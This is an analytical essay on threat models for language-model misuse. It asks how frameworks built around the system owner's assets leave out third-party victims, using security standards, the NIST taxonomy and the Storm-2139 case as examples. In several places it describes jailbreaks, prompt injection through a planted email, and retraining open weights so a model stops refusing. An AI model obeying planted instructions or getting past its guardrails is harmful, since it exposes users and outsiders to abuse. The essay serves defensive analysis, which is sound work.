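# Harm to third parties and harm to the system's owner in threat models for language model misuse

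## Assets, owners and victims: the terms of a threat model

A threat model is a written account of what someone wants to protect, who might harm it, how they might do so, and what would happen if the protection failed. Engineers write them for banking websites, phone apps and office networks, and companies that offer language models (the programs behind chatbots) write them too. In the classic method, the engineer first lists the things the system's owner values, then asks how an attacker could damage them.

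Misuse of a language model fits this method badly. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do something harmful, such as writing a stream of abuse at a named person or drawing up instructions for a weapon. The company that owns the model may lose nothing, and the people who suffer may never have used the model. Whoever writes the threat model has to decide where those people belong in it. The field's standard vocabulary is of limited help because it was developed for cases where the victim owned the system under attack.

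### Four questions about a bank

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the consultant Adam Shostack (2024) reduces threat modeling to four questions that a team can ask about almost anything, including crossing a busy street. For example, a team could ask them about a bank with a website where customers check their balances and send payments.

The first question is "What are we working on?" To answer it, the bank's engineers sketch the system, often as a diagram of how data flows between the customer's browser, the login page, the payment service and the ledger.

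Then they ask, "What can go wrong?" To answer, they need to know what the bank stands to lose. An asset is something an owner values and wants to protect, and the bank's assets include its money, its ledger, its customer records and the working website. The attacker is whoever sets out to take or damage them. ("Threat" usually means the harmful thing that could happen, though according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* some parts of the security world also use the word for the attacker.)

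Security engineers sort the damage under three heads:

- **Confidentiality** fails when a thief copies the customer records.
- **Integrity** fails when a fraudster changes the ledger so that an account holding £100 shows £100,000.
- **Availability** fails when someone floods the website with traffic and customers cannot log in.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers for each threat: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. The bank can mitigate the risk by asking for a second code at login, and transfer it by buying insurance. To illustrate elimination, Shostack describes a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents nobody will look at again. A firm that drops this step no longer has to guard the pictures.

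The last question is "Did we do a good job?", by which Shostack means whether the work was both effective and efficient. The standard in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is a "good enough" job.

Shostack also points out that every threat model has a perspective, and that teams do better when they state it. In his example, the people who build a mobile app should look for threats to the app, and the people who build the servers behind it should look for threats to the servers. The "we" in the questions also tends to determine whose losses count. At the bank, "we" means the bank. Customers suffer too when their records leak or their payments stall, but the harm reaches them through something the bank keeps, so a bank that guards its own assets also guards its customers, at least in part. A threat model written from the bank's perspective hardly covers people with no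 connection to the bank.

### Owners in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and network devices (also published as ISO/IEC 15408), defines assets from the owner's viewpoint. An asset is an entity that the owner of the product under evaluation "presumably places value on". The standard defines a threat agent as anything that can act adversely on such assets, and its examples include hackers, users who make honest errors, and accidents. Safeguarding assets is "the responsibility of owners who place value on those assets".

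A threat agent acts on an asset and impairs it, commonly through a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which lowers its value. The risk depends on how likely the threat is and on its impact on the assets. The owner imposes controls, ranging from firewalls to human guards, and should be able to defend the decision to accept the risks of exposing the assets. The term for consumers of evaluated products is "risk owners".

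Each of these steps involves an asset. If an event injures a stranger but leaves all of the owner's assets at full value, the owner therefore has no risk to record.

The standard allows a wider view, since it names three common forms of impairment without excluding others. The current edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026 and still explicitly allows for aspects of security outside the three. An owner could also list the safety of strangers among its assets, and some security engineers took outsiders into account long before language models existed. But the definitions do not require an owner to do so, so strangers are included in the threat model only at the owner's discretion.

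### The spam filter

Research on attacks against machine learning adopted the same starting point. In the 2000s this research mostly studied classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into harmful and harmless. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy of attacks on such programs, with a network intrusion detector as the running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the taxonomy and applied it to spam filters. It describes security as the protection of assets from attackers, and uses "threat model" narrowly, to mean a profile of the attacker's motives and capabilities.

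The taxonomy has three axes.

- **Influence** concerns what the attacker can reach. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the data from which the filter learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes that the finished filter already makes.
- **Security violation** concerns the kind of mistake. A filter can let a harmful message through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Integrity attacks exploit false negatives. Availability attacks deny service, usually through false positives. The 2006 version drew availability more broadly, as so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless.
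- **Specificity** concerns how choosy the attacker is. A targeted attack aims at one particular message, and an indiscriminate attack at any of a broad class. In practice this is a spectrum.

The three axes have two options each, which gives eight classes of attack. An "integrity" violation here means that hostile input has got past the filter to whatever it protects, which differs slightly from the bank example, where it meant that someone had altered a record.

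Suppose a spammer wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the filter retrains regularly on incoming mail. Before the campaign, the spammer sends a harmless message made of the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" To a filter that looks only at which words occur, the two are identical. If the filter learns that the first message to arrive is legitimate, it will probably pass the sales pitch later. The trick depends on the filter retraining in time, and Barreno and colleagues warn that it may fail for spam containing words that are strong signs of spam in themselves. This is a causative integrity attack, and it is targeted if the spammer has that one pitch to deliver. The 2010 paper sets it beside three other scenarios:

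| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: normal mail suffers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Causative** | Train the filter on harmless messages that resemble the coming spam | Mix ordinary words into spam, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise the spam so that the existing filter misses it | Flood a target's inbox |

The losers in these cases are fairly easy to identify. When spam gets through, the operator has a filter that does not work, users get junk in their inboxes, and the spammer may make some sales. When the filter blocks legitimate mail, users miss messages and may stop using the filter, which is presumably the attacker's goal.

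Barreno and colleagues turn this into a game between two players. The attacker chooses or alters data, and the defender chooses the procedure by which the filter learns. Each player has a cost function, which assigns a number to every combination of a message x, its true label y and the label f(x) that the filter gives it. A negative cost is a benefit. For ease of exposition they assume that whatever costs the defender benefits the attacker by a similar amount, and the reverse. Writing C_D for the defender's cost and C_A for the attacker's, that comes to roughly

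C_A(x, y, f(x)) = −C_D(x, y, f(x)).

They add that their arguments do not need this simplification and extend to arbitrary cost functions. The simplification is reasonable for spam, and it makes a defender's own losses a fair measure of the harm the attacker has done.

A distinction in the 2006 paper shows why it works. The paper reserves "attack" for an act against the learning system and "intrusion" for an act against the computers that the system protects. The detector and those computers normally belong to the same party, so that party is harmed if the detector fails.

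In one of the 2010 examples, an unscrupulous merchant wants an intrusion detector to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store. The two-player game describes this case well if the competitor runs the detector, because the competitor is then the defender. But if an intermediate network runs it, most of the loss falls on the competitor, which has no move and no cost function in the game.

### Language models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

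A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A developer is the organisation that trains the model and sets its restrictions. A deployer builds a product on a developer's model, such as a travel firm that puts a booking assistant on its website. The user types the requests. A third party is any person or organisation outside these roles that the exchange between user and model can harm.

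Developers restrict what their models will produce by training them to refuse certain requests and by using separate programs to screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer has restricted. The attacker is the user, who wants that output.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. For example, a man asks his assistant program to summarise his inbox, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. Conventional security terms fit this case well, since the man owns the emails and they lose their confidentiality if the assistant obeys. Usage varies in the literature. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards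 and Technology, call the planted kind "indirect prompt injection" and put misuse in a separate class.

Some researchers had already built threat models around harm to people outside the system. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, surveyed how attackers could use generated text against others, and excluded attacks on the models themselves unless generated text played a part in them. Their list includes phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), disinformation and fake product reviews. Two of their cases had already happened. In one, someone trained GPT-J, an openly available model, on posts from 4chan's politics board and used it to post there. At its peak, it produced roughly a tenth of the board's activity over 24 hours. In the other, someone submitted text from OpenAI's GPT-2 to a federal website for public comments until it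 made up half of all the comments. OpenAI had withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of abuse, but by then anyone could download either model, so neither project needed access to the developers' computers. The projects harmed the board's readers and whoever had to make sense of the public comments.

### Stolen weights and weapons instructions

Consider two people who attack the same developer. One breaks into its servers and copies the weights of its best model. The developer spent a great deal of money on those weights and sells access to them, and now a rival may have them for nothing. This is a loss of confidentiality, and the victim is the owner. (The thief may go on to harm other people with the copy, but the developer has a loss to record on the day of the theft.)

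The other person opens an ordinary account, jailbreaks the model and obtains usable instructions for a weapon. The developer's data and model weights are untouched, and the service runs normally for everyone else. If the user builds the weapon, the victims will be people who had no part in the exchange. In the terms of the spam filter game, the attacker has gained, the defender has lost almost nothing, and the large loss falls on people for whom the game has no function.

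The developer arguably loses something too when a model is jailbroken. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish security, which protects a system against malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects the outside world against the system. They respond to critics of jailbreak research who complained that jailbroken models' bomb-making answers were too naive to endanger anyone. They reply that a security engineer can treat the guardrail as a critical property of the system and count its failure as a security failure, even if the harm to others is moderate. They argue that studying the guardrail separately from the harm its failure causes prepares developers for more capable models, whose failures would do more damage.

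That seems right, and it gives the developer a reason to repair the guardrail before a disaster happens, but it doesn't measure the harm. A guardrail against insults and a guardrail against nerve agents can fail in the same way, and a threat model that records only the failure will rank the two equally. The developer may also lose customers or face a lawsuit if someone traces a death back to its model, but those losses depend on the tracing, and there is no particular reason for them to match what the victims lost.

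So the person writing the threat model has three problems that the bank's engineers mostly did not. The first is deciding what to list as the protected asset and the attacker's goal when the misuse leaves everything the owner has intact. The second is estimating and weighing a harm that does not show up among the developer's own losses, and deciding how much the developer should spend to prevent it. The third is deciding who is responsible when the harm occurs: the user who asked, the deployer who offered the product, or the developer who trained the language model.

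## Listing who attacks, who gains and who is harmed

The bank's engineers could start from a list of assets because most of the people they needed to protect had a stake in one of them. For a language model service, it is safer to start from a list of people. The writer can do this with a simple table that has a row for each threat and columns for who attacks, who gains, who is harmed, who can see the harm and who can stop it. The last two columns matter because misuse is often noticed by people who have no control over the model, and the company that controls it may be unaware of the harm.

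| Threat | Attacker | Beneficiary | Victim | Who can see the harm | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen account credentials | An outsider who takes a customer's password or key | The thief, and anyone who buys access from the thief | The customer who pays for the use; the company that runs the service | The customer, from the bill; the company, from odd patterns of use | The customer, by guarding the key; the company, by cancelling it |
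| Prompt injection against a user | An outsider who plants instructions in an email or web page | The same outsider | The user whose assistant obeys | Perhaps nobody at first; later the user | The developer and the deployer, by limiting what the assistant may do |
| Weapons instructions elicited by a user | The user | The user | Whoever is in reach of the weapon | The developer, if it monitors conversations; everyone, after an attack | The developer, before the answer goes out; later the police |
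| Abusive text aimed at a named person | The user | The user | The person named | That person, once the text arrives; the website that carries it | The developer, before the text exists; the website, afterwards |

A customer whose API key is stolen will probably find out when the bill comes, and has a contract with the company and somewhere to complain. A user whose assistant leaks his inbox may take longer to notice, but he also has an account with the company.

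The people who could be harmed by a weapon built with a model's help have no account with the service. They don't know that the conversation with the model took place, so they can't report it or take precautions. The developer may be the only party able to see any sign of the attack beforehand. A person named in abusive text, by contrast, may see the harm before anyone else does, but has no control over the model that wrote the text and probably can't tell which model it was.

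### What a jailbreak targets

Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024), in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, offer a ready-made way to fill in the victim column. They study attacks that work only through the text passing between a user and a model, which leaves out break-ins to the servers. They sort these attacks by target:

- **The user.** Someone interferes with the exchange. In one example, an attacker alters a lawyer's request for relevant precedents so that it asks for fictional ones. Eavesdropping belongs here too.
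- **The model.** Someone disrupts the model or coaxes it into unintended output. Examples are copying its weights, slowing it down with requests that take unusual effort to process, and prompt injection, by which Derner and colleagues mean getting the model to do things it was not meant to do.
- **A third party.** Someone uses the model as a tool against people outside the exchange, for instance to write phishing emails, spam, hate speech or malicious code.

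They also label each attack by the familiar trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Derner and colleagues want the categories to be mutually exclusive, but they overlap for misuse. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and has it write a false accusation against a named woman. This belongs under "the model", because Derner and colleagues say prompt injection can produce defamatory content, and they describe the damage as a loss of integrity in the model and its output. It also belongs under "a third party", where they list defamatory statements as a cause of distress to the people targeted.

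The same thing happens in their own experiments on ChatGPT. They used role-playing instructions to make it reveal personal information about a prominent politician, and classified this as an attack on the model. They also had it write a phishing email that promised employees a pay rise, and classified that as an attack on a third party. But the politician, like the employees, was not part of the conversation.

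The problem seems to be that "target" can mean either the thing an attacker manipulates or the person an attacker hurts. The ambiguity doesn't matter when an eavesdropper intercepts a user's messages, because the user is the target in both senses. It matters when a jailbreaker manipulates the model and hurts someone else. A milder form of the problem arises when a hidden email makes an assistant leak its user's inbox, because prompt injection is classified as an attack on the model but the victim is the user.

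The taxonomy can reasonably be defended as a way to classify techniques. Derner and colleagues point out that attackers can string attacks together into a kill chain, in which each attack makes the next one possible. On this reading, the jailbreak is an attack on the model and sending the accusation is a separate attack on the woman, each with its own heading. But a threat model also has to cover what harm the whole incident does and to whom, and a reviewer who files the jailbreak under "the model" and goes no further leaves the woman out. In a table of parties, it is best to list the model as the means of an attack rather than as a victim.

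### Malicious users and outside attackers

The attacker column needs to show whether the attacker is the model's user. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish a malicious user who jailbreaks a model from someone who plants a prompt injection to hijack an honest user's model. In both settings, the target is a model that developers have trained to follow certain principles.

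They call the planter a "malicious third-party", which is awkward because "third party" otherwise means the bystander who is harmed. Derner and colleagues use the phrase both ways in a single paper. "Outside attacker" is clearer.

Carlini and colleagues note that a malicious user does not need stealth, whereas an outside attacker may face stricter constraints, presumably because an honest user might notice the planted text. An honest user may also help the defender by complaining if the assistant does something strange. When the user is the attacker, the developer is the only party to the conversation who wants the attack to fail.

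The attacker and victim columns have to be filled in separately for each threat, because the type of attacker doesn't determine who is harmed. For example, an outside attacker could plant an instruction that makes a man's assistant send abuse to his colleague. The man is neither the attacker nor the main victim, although the messages come from his address.

In their experiments Carlini and colleagues set aside the question of who is attacking whom. They looked for any input that would make a model produce toxic language, and counted an attack as successful if the output contained a chosen word, such as a curse. If Gen(X) is the model's reply to an input X, their definition is that X causes harm when

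isToxic(Gen(X)) = true.

This is a sensible way to test how well a model's training holds up, because a computer can check it thousands of times. But the formula doesn't include the victim, so a curse that a researcher reads alone counts the same as one that someone sends to a frightened teenager. A team that uses this kind of test in a threat model still has to identify who could be harmed.

### Storm-2139

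Microsoft brought a lawsuit over a case in which two rows of the table occur together. Microsoft is the deployer and OpenAI the developer, because Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service sells access to OpenAI's models. One of these models, DALL-E, makes images from written descriptions. It isn't strictly a language model, but the parties have the same roles.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four of them, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that the company tracks as Storm-2139, in which creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. The account that follows consists of Microsoft's allegations, not findings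 by a court.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was generating prohibited content with its customers' API keys, the strings of characters that let customers' software use the service. The defendants had stolen keys from several customers, such as companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used the service to make thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft eventually invalidated and replaced the keys, and says the defendants would otherwise have kept using them beyond September 2024.

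The theft and the images had different victims. The theft drained paying customers' accounts and took Microsoft months to investigate. The images harmed the people they depicted, who may never have had a Microsoft account. The beneficiaries also differed, since the providers sold access and the users got the pictures.

The complaint suggests that these harms can occur separately. Microsoft says that four of the unnamed users made abusive images of celebrities. Another three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used the stolen access but do not seem to have made anything that broke the terms of use. If so, those three harmed Microsoft and its customers without making abusive images of anyone. Someone could also pay for their own account, get past the restrictions and make the same kind of images. The people depicted would then be the main victims, and no customer would have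 lost money.

All seven of Microsoft's legal claims rest on harm to Microsoft or its customers. They cover unauthorised access to its computers, breaches of copyright law (two claims), misuse of its trademark, racketeering, trespass and interference with its customer contracts. The trademark claim deals most directly with what the images show. The service labels each image as coming from Microsoft, and the company argues that harmful images carrying its name damage its reputation.

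Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 per violation on each of its two copyright claims, as an alternative to its actual losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations, which would bring each claim to between $500,000 and $6.25 million at the minimum count. The sum depends on how often the defendants got around Microsoft's controls or supplied tools for doing so, and the number of women shown in the pictures doesn't affect it.

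Companies normally sue over their own losses, and Microsoft did take some care to protect the people depicted. It left them unnamed and kept its filings free of the images to stop the images from spreading further. But a threat model based on the seven claims would list Microsoft and its customers as victims and omit the celebrities.

### Outsiders in older security standards

It is tempting to conclude that classic security ignores outsiders altogether. That is too strong, and two established standards show why.

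The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote mainly for federal agencies, lists the harms an assessor should consider, both to an organisation's own operations and assets and to individuals, other organisations and the nation. The harms listed for individuals include injury or loss of life, psychological mistreatment, identity theft and damage to reputation. These would describe quite well the harm to the victims of a weapon or the target of an abusive message. Assessors using the guide should also identify threats that an attacker directs through one organisation against another, which is close to what happens when someone misuses a language model.

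However, the guide defines information security risks as those that "arise from the loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or information systems. A stranger's injury therefore counts if it follows from such a loss, for example if someone tampers with a hospital's records and a patient receives the wrong drug. The definition is much harder to apply to a weapons recipe that a model gives to a paying user while the service runs normally. An assessor could call the failed guardrail a loss of integrity, much as Qi and colleagues suggest treating it as a security failure, but the guide doesn't encourage that reading. The guide's form for recording harm also has a space for the affected asset.

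It is also unclear whom the guide means by "individuals". NIST elsewhere describes them as people who belong to the organisation or whom it serves, and the other organisations as partners and collaborators. On that description, someone with no connection to the organisation is covered only as part of "the Nation at large".

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), goes further and has engineers rate possible damage by its effect on road users. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists the four kinds of consequence they consider: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They rate each on a four-level scale from negligible to severe.

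Road users include people who have nothing to do with the car's owner. The software vendor itemis cites an example from an annex to the standard, in which a car's high beam stays on and blinds oncoming drivers. Engineers must rate the harm to those drivers, but according to itemis, the standard lets them choose whether to count the manufacturer's loss from a recall. This is almost the reverse of the Common Criteria, which puts the owner's losses first.

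A threat modeler who wants to list third parties as victims has good precedents in the car standard and NIST's definition, and the car standard is the stronger of the two. But neither quite gives a reason to list them when the system is working. The car standard's example is a headlight that has malfunctioned, and NIST's definition starts from the loss of some security property. A model that writes abuse for a user may have failed only by not refusing. If it had no restriction on that kind of text, it hasn't failed at all, yet the person who receives the abuse is no better off. For misuse, the list of victims has to be based on the harm a user could do with the output, whether or not anything in the system fails.

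### The user who harms himself

Suppose a user in distress persuades a model to tell him how to injure himself. He is both attacker and victim, and it isn't obvious that anyone benefits. This case doesn't fit well under any of Derner and colleagues' headings. The attacks on users they describe require someone else to come between the user and the model, and the man isn't a third party either, because he is using the model himself.

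Deployers also guard against users harming themselves. The filter that Microsoft describes in its complaint screens for self-harm as well as hate, sexual content and violence. If a threat model doesn't list users who harm themselves, it omits the people the self-harm category is meant to protect.

He should probably be listed in both columns, with "attacker" understood as only a label. His case still calls for a different response from the others, because closing the account, a normal response to an attacker, could leave him worse off. His family may be best placed to see the danger, but they never see the conversation, and they would suffer too if he acted on it. People also disagree about how much weight a developer should give to harm that an adult chooses for himself. The table can't settle that disagreement, but including his row ensures that the question is raised.

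### The victim nobody can name

It is sometimes unclear whom to list as the victim. The victims of a weapon depend on where someone uses it, which nobody knows when the model answers. The harm from disinformation is spread across so many readers that no single reader could point to a loss. The celebrities in the Storm-2139 case have not been named publicly, although Microsoft evidently knows who at least some of them are.

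In these cases, a description such as "people downwind of the release" or "officials who rely on public comments" is a better entry than "unknown", which a busy reviewer may read as "none". A description also lets the team estimate how many such people there might be.

Victims like these can't complain in time, so the column for who can see the harm needs more thought than usual. When the misuse involves a weapon, the developer may be the only one able to spot it before the attack. An agency that receives a flood of fake public comments is more likely than the developer to notice them, and a threat modeler could ask whether the agency has any way to reach the developer.

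### The customer who is the adversary

Derner and colleagues warn that keeping strangers out isn't enough to secure a language model, since registered users can launch attacks through the prompt. Deployers can also be attackers. For example, a company could buy access to a model to build a product for harassing people.

Procedures designed for honest customers can backfire when the customer is the adversary. Microsoft's complaint describes one such procedure. Once the company confirms that an account is being used abusively, it emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, typically gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. This helps a customer whose key was stolen, but it also warns an abusive customer that Microsoft has noticed.

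Microsoft's ability to see how its service is used also depends on the customer. The service ordinarily keeps prompts and outputs for up to thirty days so that staff can review suspicious ones, but customers who meet certain conditions can have this storage turned off for good reasons, such as handling confidential data. A threat model should still have a row for the approved customer who turns out to be dishonest, and that row can't simply list Microsoft in the column for who can see the harm.

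The beneficiary column also changes, because an abuser with a paid account brings revenue to the company that runs the service, while a thief using a stolen key costs it money. Microsoft's complaint alleges that the Storm-2139 defendants stole access partly to avoid paying for it. If they had paid, the company would have earned revenue from the same images, at least until someone noticed the abuse. It would then belong in the column for who can stop the harm and, in a small way, in the column for who gains from it.

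### Signs that someone is missing

A team can spot a missing victim more easily by following an incident through to the end than by rereading the list, which doesn't show who was left out. If someone is still being harmed after the team applies the remedy in a row, that row has omitted a victim. For example, replacing the stolen keys protected Microsoft's customers from further charges, but it did nothing about images that were already in circulation.

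Another sign is a safeguard that matches no row, such as a self-harm filter in a threat model that lists only attacks on other people. A complaint from someone who doesn't appear in the table is also a sign, though by then the harm has already happened.

Some people are harmed only because of how the company responds to an attack. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the Storm-2139 group relied on. After the seizure and the unsealing of the court filings, members of the group's online channels posted the names, personal details and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Someone drawing up a threat model for an image generator would probably not have thought of the lawyers. A team that plans to sue or expose its attackers could now add lawyers to its list of people who might be harmed.

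A reviewer can also check the table for missing victims without waiting for an incident. For each row, the reviewer assumes that the attacker paid for the account, stole nothing and left the service working for everyone else. If that empties the victim column but someone outside the company could still be hurt, that person belongs in the table.

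## Stating the attacker's goal when the owner's assets are intact

After naming a victim in a row of the table, the team still has to write down the attacker's goal. This is easy for weight theft, where the goal is to copy the weights, but harder when the attacker takes nothing from the owner.

Suppose a man wants to frighten his former partner and asks a chatbot to write messages to her. A team could describe his goal as getting past the developer's restrictions, defeating the model's guardrail, or frightening the woman. Sometimes all three describe the same event, but the choice affects what the team tests, which incidents it counts, and whether the woman appears in the threat model.

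### From abuse to misuse in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues defined this kind of goal differently in two successive editions of their NIST taxonomy. Both editions keep the classic goals of breaking availability, integrity and privacy, and add a fourth for generative AI.

The 2023 edition, published in January 2024, calls the fourth goal "abuse violations". An attacker commits one by repurposing a system's intended use to achieve their own objectives. The examples include promoting hate speech, producing media that incites violence against specific groups, and writing malicious code for a cyberattack. The victims in these examples are fairly easy to identify, but a victim isn't part of the definition. The attacker only has to use the system for something other than its intended purpose, so a student who gets a shop's customer service bot to do his algebra homework has arguably committed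 an abuse violation too.

The class also included both jailbreaks, which often harm outsiders, and prompt injection, which often harms the user. In one prompt injection example, planted text makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent website. In another, researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Wrong summaries of documents appeared under both abuse and integrity. Classifying an incident as an abuse violation didn't show whether the user had caused the harm or suffered it.

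In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced "abuse" with "misuse enablement", in which the attacker seeks to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions" that the system's owner has placed on its use. These restrictions include safety training and system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer or deployer adds to each conversation. The definition mentions restrictions meant to prevent harm to others only as an example.

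The new definition no longer refers to hate speech or incitement. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers can often use the same techniques against different models and for different kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can classify the techniques without specifying the misuse. The 2025 edition also drops the separate section on abuse through planted instructions, which removes some of the confusion about the user's role.

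This is an improvement for a catalogue of techniques, but it gives less attention to the victims. The only source cited for the clause about harm to others is a magazine article about Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which learned racist language from Twitter users. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides from that spring, lists the four goals together, all described as things that happen to the system: disrupting access to the model, causing incorrect output, learning about its training data or parameters, and circumventing the owner's restrictions.

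### Breaches without victims and victims without breaches

Suppose the man's chatbot has a restriction on threats, and he jailbreaks it to get a threatening message, which he sends to the woman. Under the 2025 definition, this is misuse enablement. If he instead uses a model whose developer never restricted threats, he can get the same message by asking once. There is then no violation, because he hasn't circumvented anything, but the woman receives the same threat.

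The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm. A developer could reduce the number to zero by lifting every restriction, and might see it rise after adding a useful one. The older definition of abuse fits this case better, because the man is using the system for something its developer presumably didn't intend, whether or not anyone restricted that use.

The word "technical" also excludes some cases. A developer's terms of use may forbid harassment, but if the model doesn't refuse to write the threat, the man has broken the terms without getting past a technical restriction.

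It can also be unclear who the owner is. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can retrain a copy so that it stops refusing requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. It fits the definition if the owner is the original model's developer. But a person running the copy on his own computer could say that he owns that system and has placed no restrictions on it.

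The definition also covers breaches that harm nobody. Suppose a travel firm's system prompt restricts its booking assistant to travel topics, and a customer gets it to write a limerick. This fits the definition because the customer has deliberately circumvented a technical restriction.

| | Someone outside is harmed | Nobody outside is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The user gets past a restriction** | The man jailbreaks a model and sends the threat | A customer talks a travel assistant into writing a limerick |
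| **The user gets past nothing** | The man gets the same threat from a model with no restriction on threats | A customer books a train |

A goal written in terms of restrictions covers the top row of this table, but a threat model meant to protect outsiders needs to cover the left column, which shares only one cell with that row.

### The guardrail as the thing to protect

A developer can also treat the guardrail itself as an asset, as Qi and colleagues propose when they call it a critical property of the system. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) analyse a security problem in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and their examples of assets include the critical functions that an AI system performs. In the man's case, the asset is the model's ability to refuse to write threats, the adversary is the man, and the vulnerability is whatever weakness in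 the training lets his request through. This description covers all three elements without mentioning the woman.

Qi and colleagues describe the attacks and defences around a guardrail as a "self-contained security game". Security engineers often work on an abstract property this way, without determining what every failure would lead to.

Part of the case for this approach is that attackers can cause failures deliberately. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs by chance once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. A developer therefore can't be very reassured if ordinary users rarely see the guardrail fail. It has to look for the worst input someone could find, and its engineers can do this without knowing who would be hurt.

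The approach also lets engineers intervene early. In the sequence Qi and colleagues describe, an attacker first compromises some property of the system, then the system behaves abnormally, which may harm people outside. If the guardrail holds, the sequence stops at the first step, and the engineers don't have to predict the rest.

The drawback is that all breaches count alike. Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests for which an attack gets an answer. Suppose a test contains 90 requests for rude jokes and 10 for weapon plans. An attack that gets 45 jokes and no plans has a success rate of 45%, while one that gets five working plans and no jokes has a success rate of 5%. The first is rated nine times as successful, although the second is far more dangerous to the public.

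A team could correct for this by scoring each request for severity, but the scores would have to come from an estimate of who could be hurt and how badly, which the guardrail goal leaves out. Qi and colleagues argue that risk management has to cover harm to the outside world as well as attacks on the system.

*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that too much of the jailbreak literature uses advanced optimisation methods to search for worst-case inputs, and that researchers haven't considered carefully enough whether the jailbreaks they find are relevant to real safety issues. They have also mostly ignored attackers who work over several turns of a conversation, although such attackers are very common.

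According to the abstract, the success rates may also be inflated. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a newer model may answer a sensitive question that an older one would have refused. A test based on the older standard can record this answer as a successful attack even though the developer wanted the model to give it. Such a case may involve neither a victim nor a breach. The abstract gives no figures for these points, but a team can check its own tests for this problem by comparing the list of prohibited requests with the developer's current policy.

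### Harm that depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the harm instead. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it. The same output can be useful in one setting and harmful in another, and an attacker can withhold the context from the model.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and that she should open an attachment. Those words are not malicious, and thousands of honest emails contain them. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

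Disinformation can also be built from true statements. Research on social media found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore use even a model that refused every request for a falsehood, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself.

The man in the earlier example doesn't need a threat either. He could ask for a friendly note that says, "Hope you're enjoying the new flat. The bakery on the corner is lovely." The note would be kind from a friend, but the woman has moved away to avoid this man, and she would learn from it that he knows where she lives. The model has no reason to refuse, and its guardrail has worked as its developer intended. A threat model that defines the attacker's goal as breaching a restriction or making the guardrail fail doesn't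 cover this message, which may frighten her more than an open threat.

This case is also hard to place under Lin and colleagues' definitions. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resilience to intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The man intends the harm, but he hasn't attacked the system. If a company divides work between safety and security teams along these lines, each team could reasonably think the woman is the other's concern.

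Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person depicted has consented. A developer that wants to prevent such images has to block all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that worthwhile, because it burdens honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

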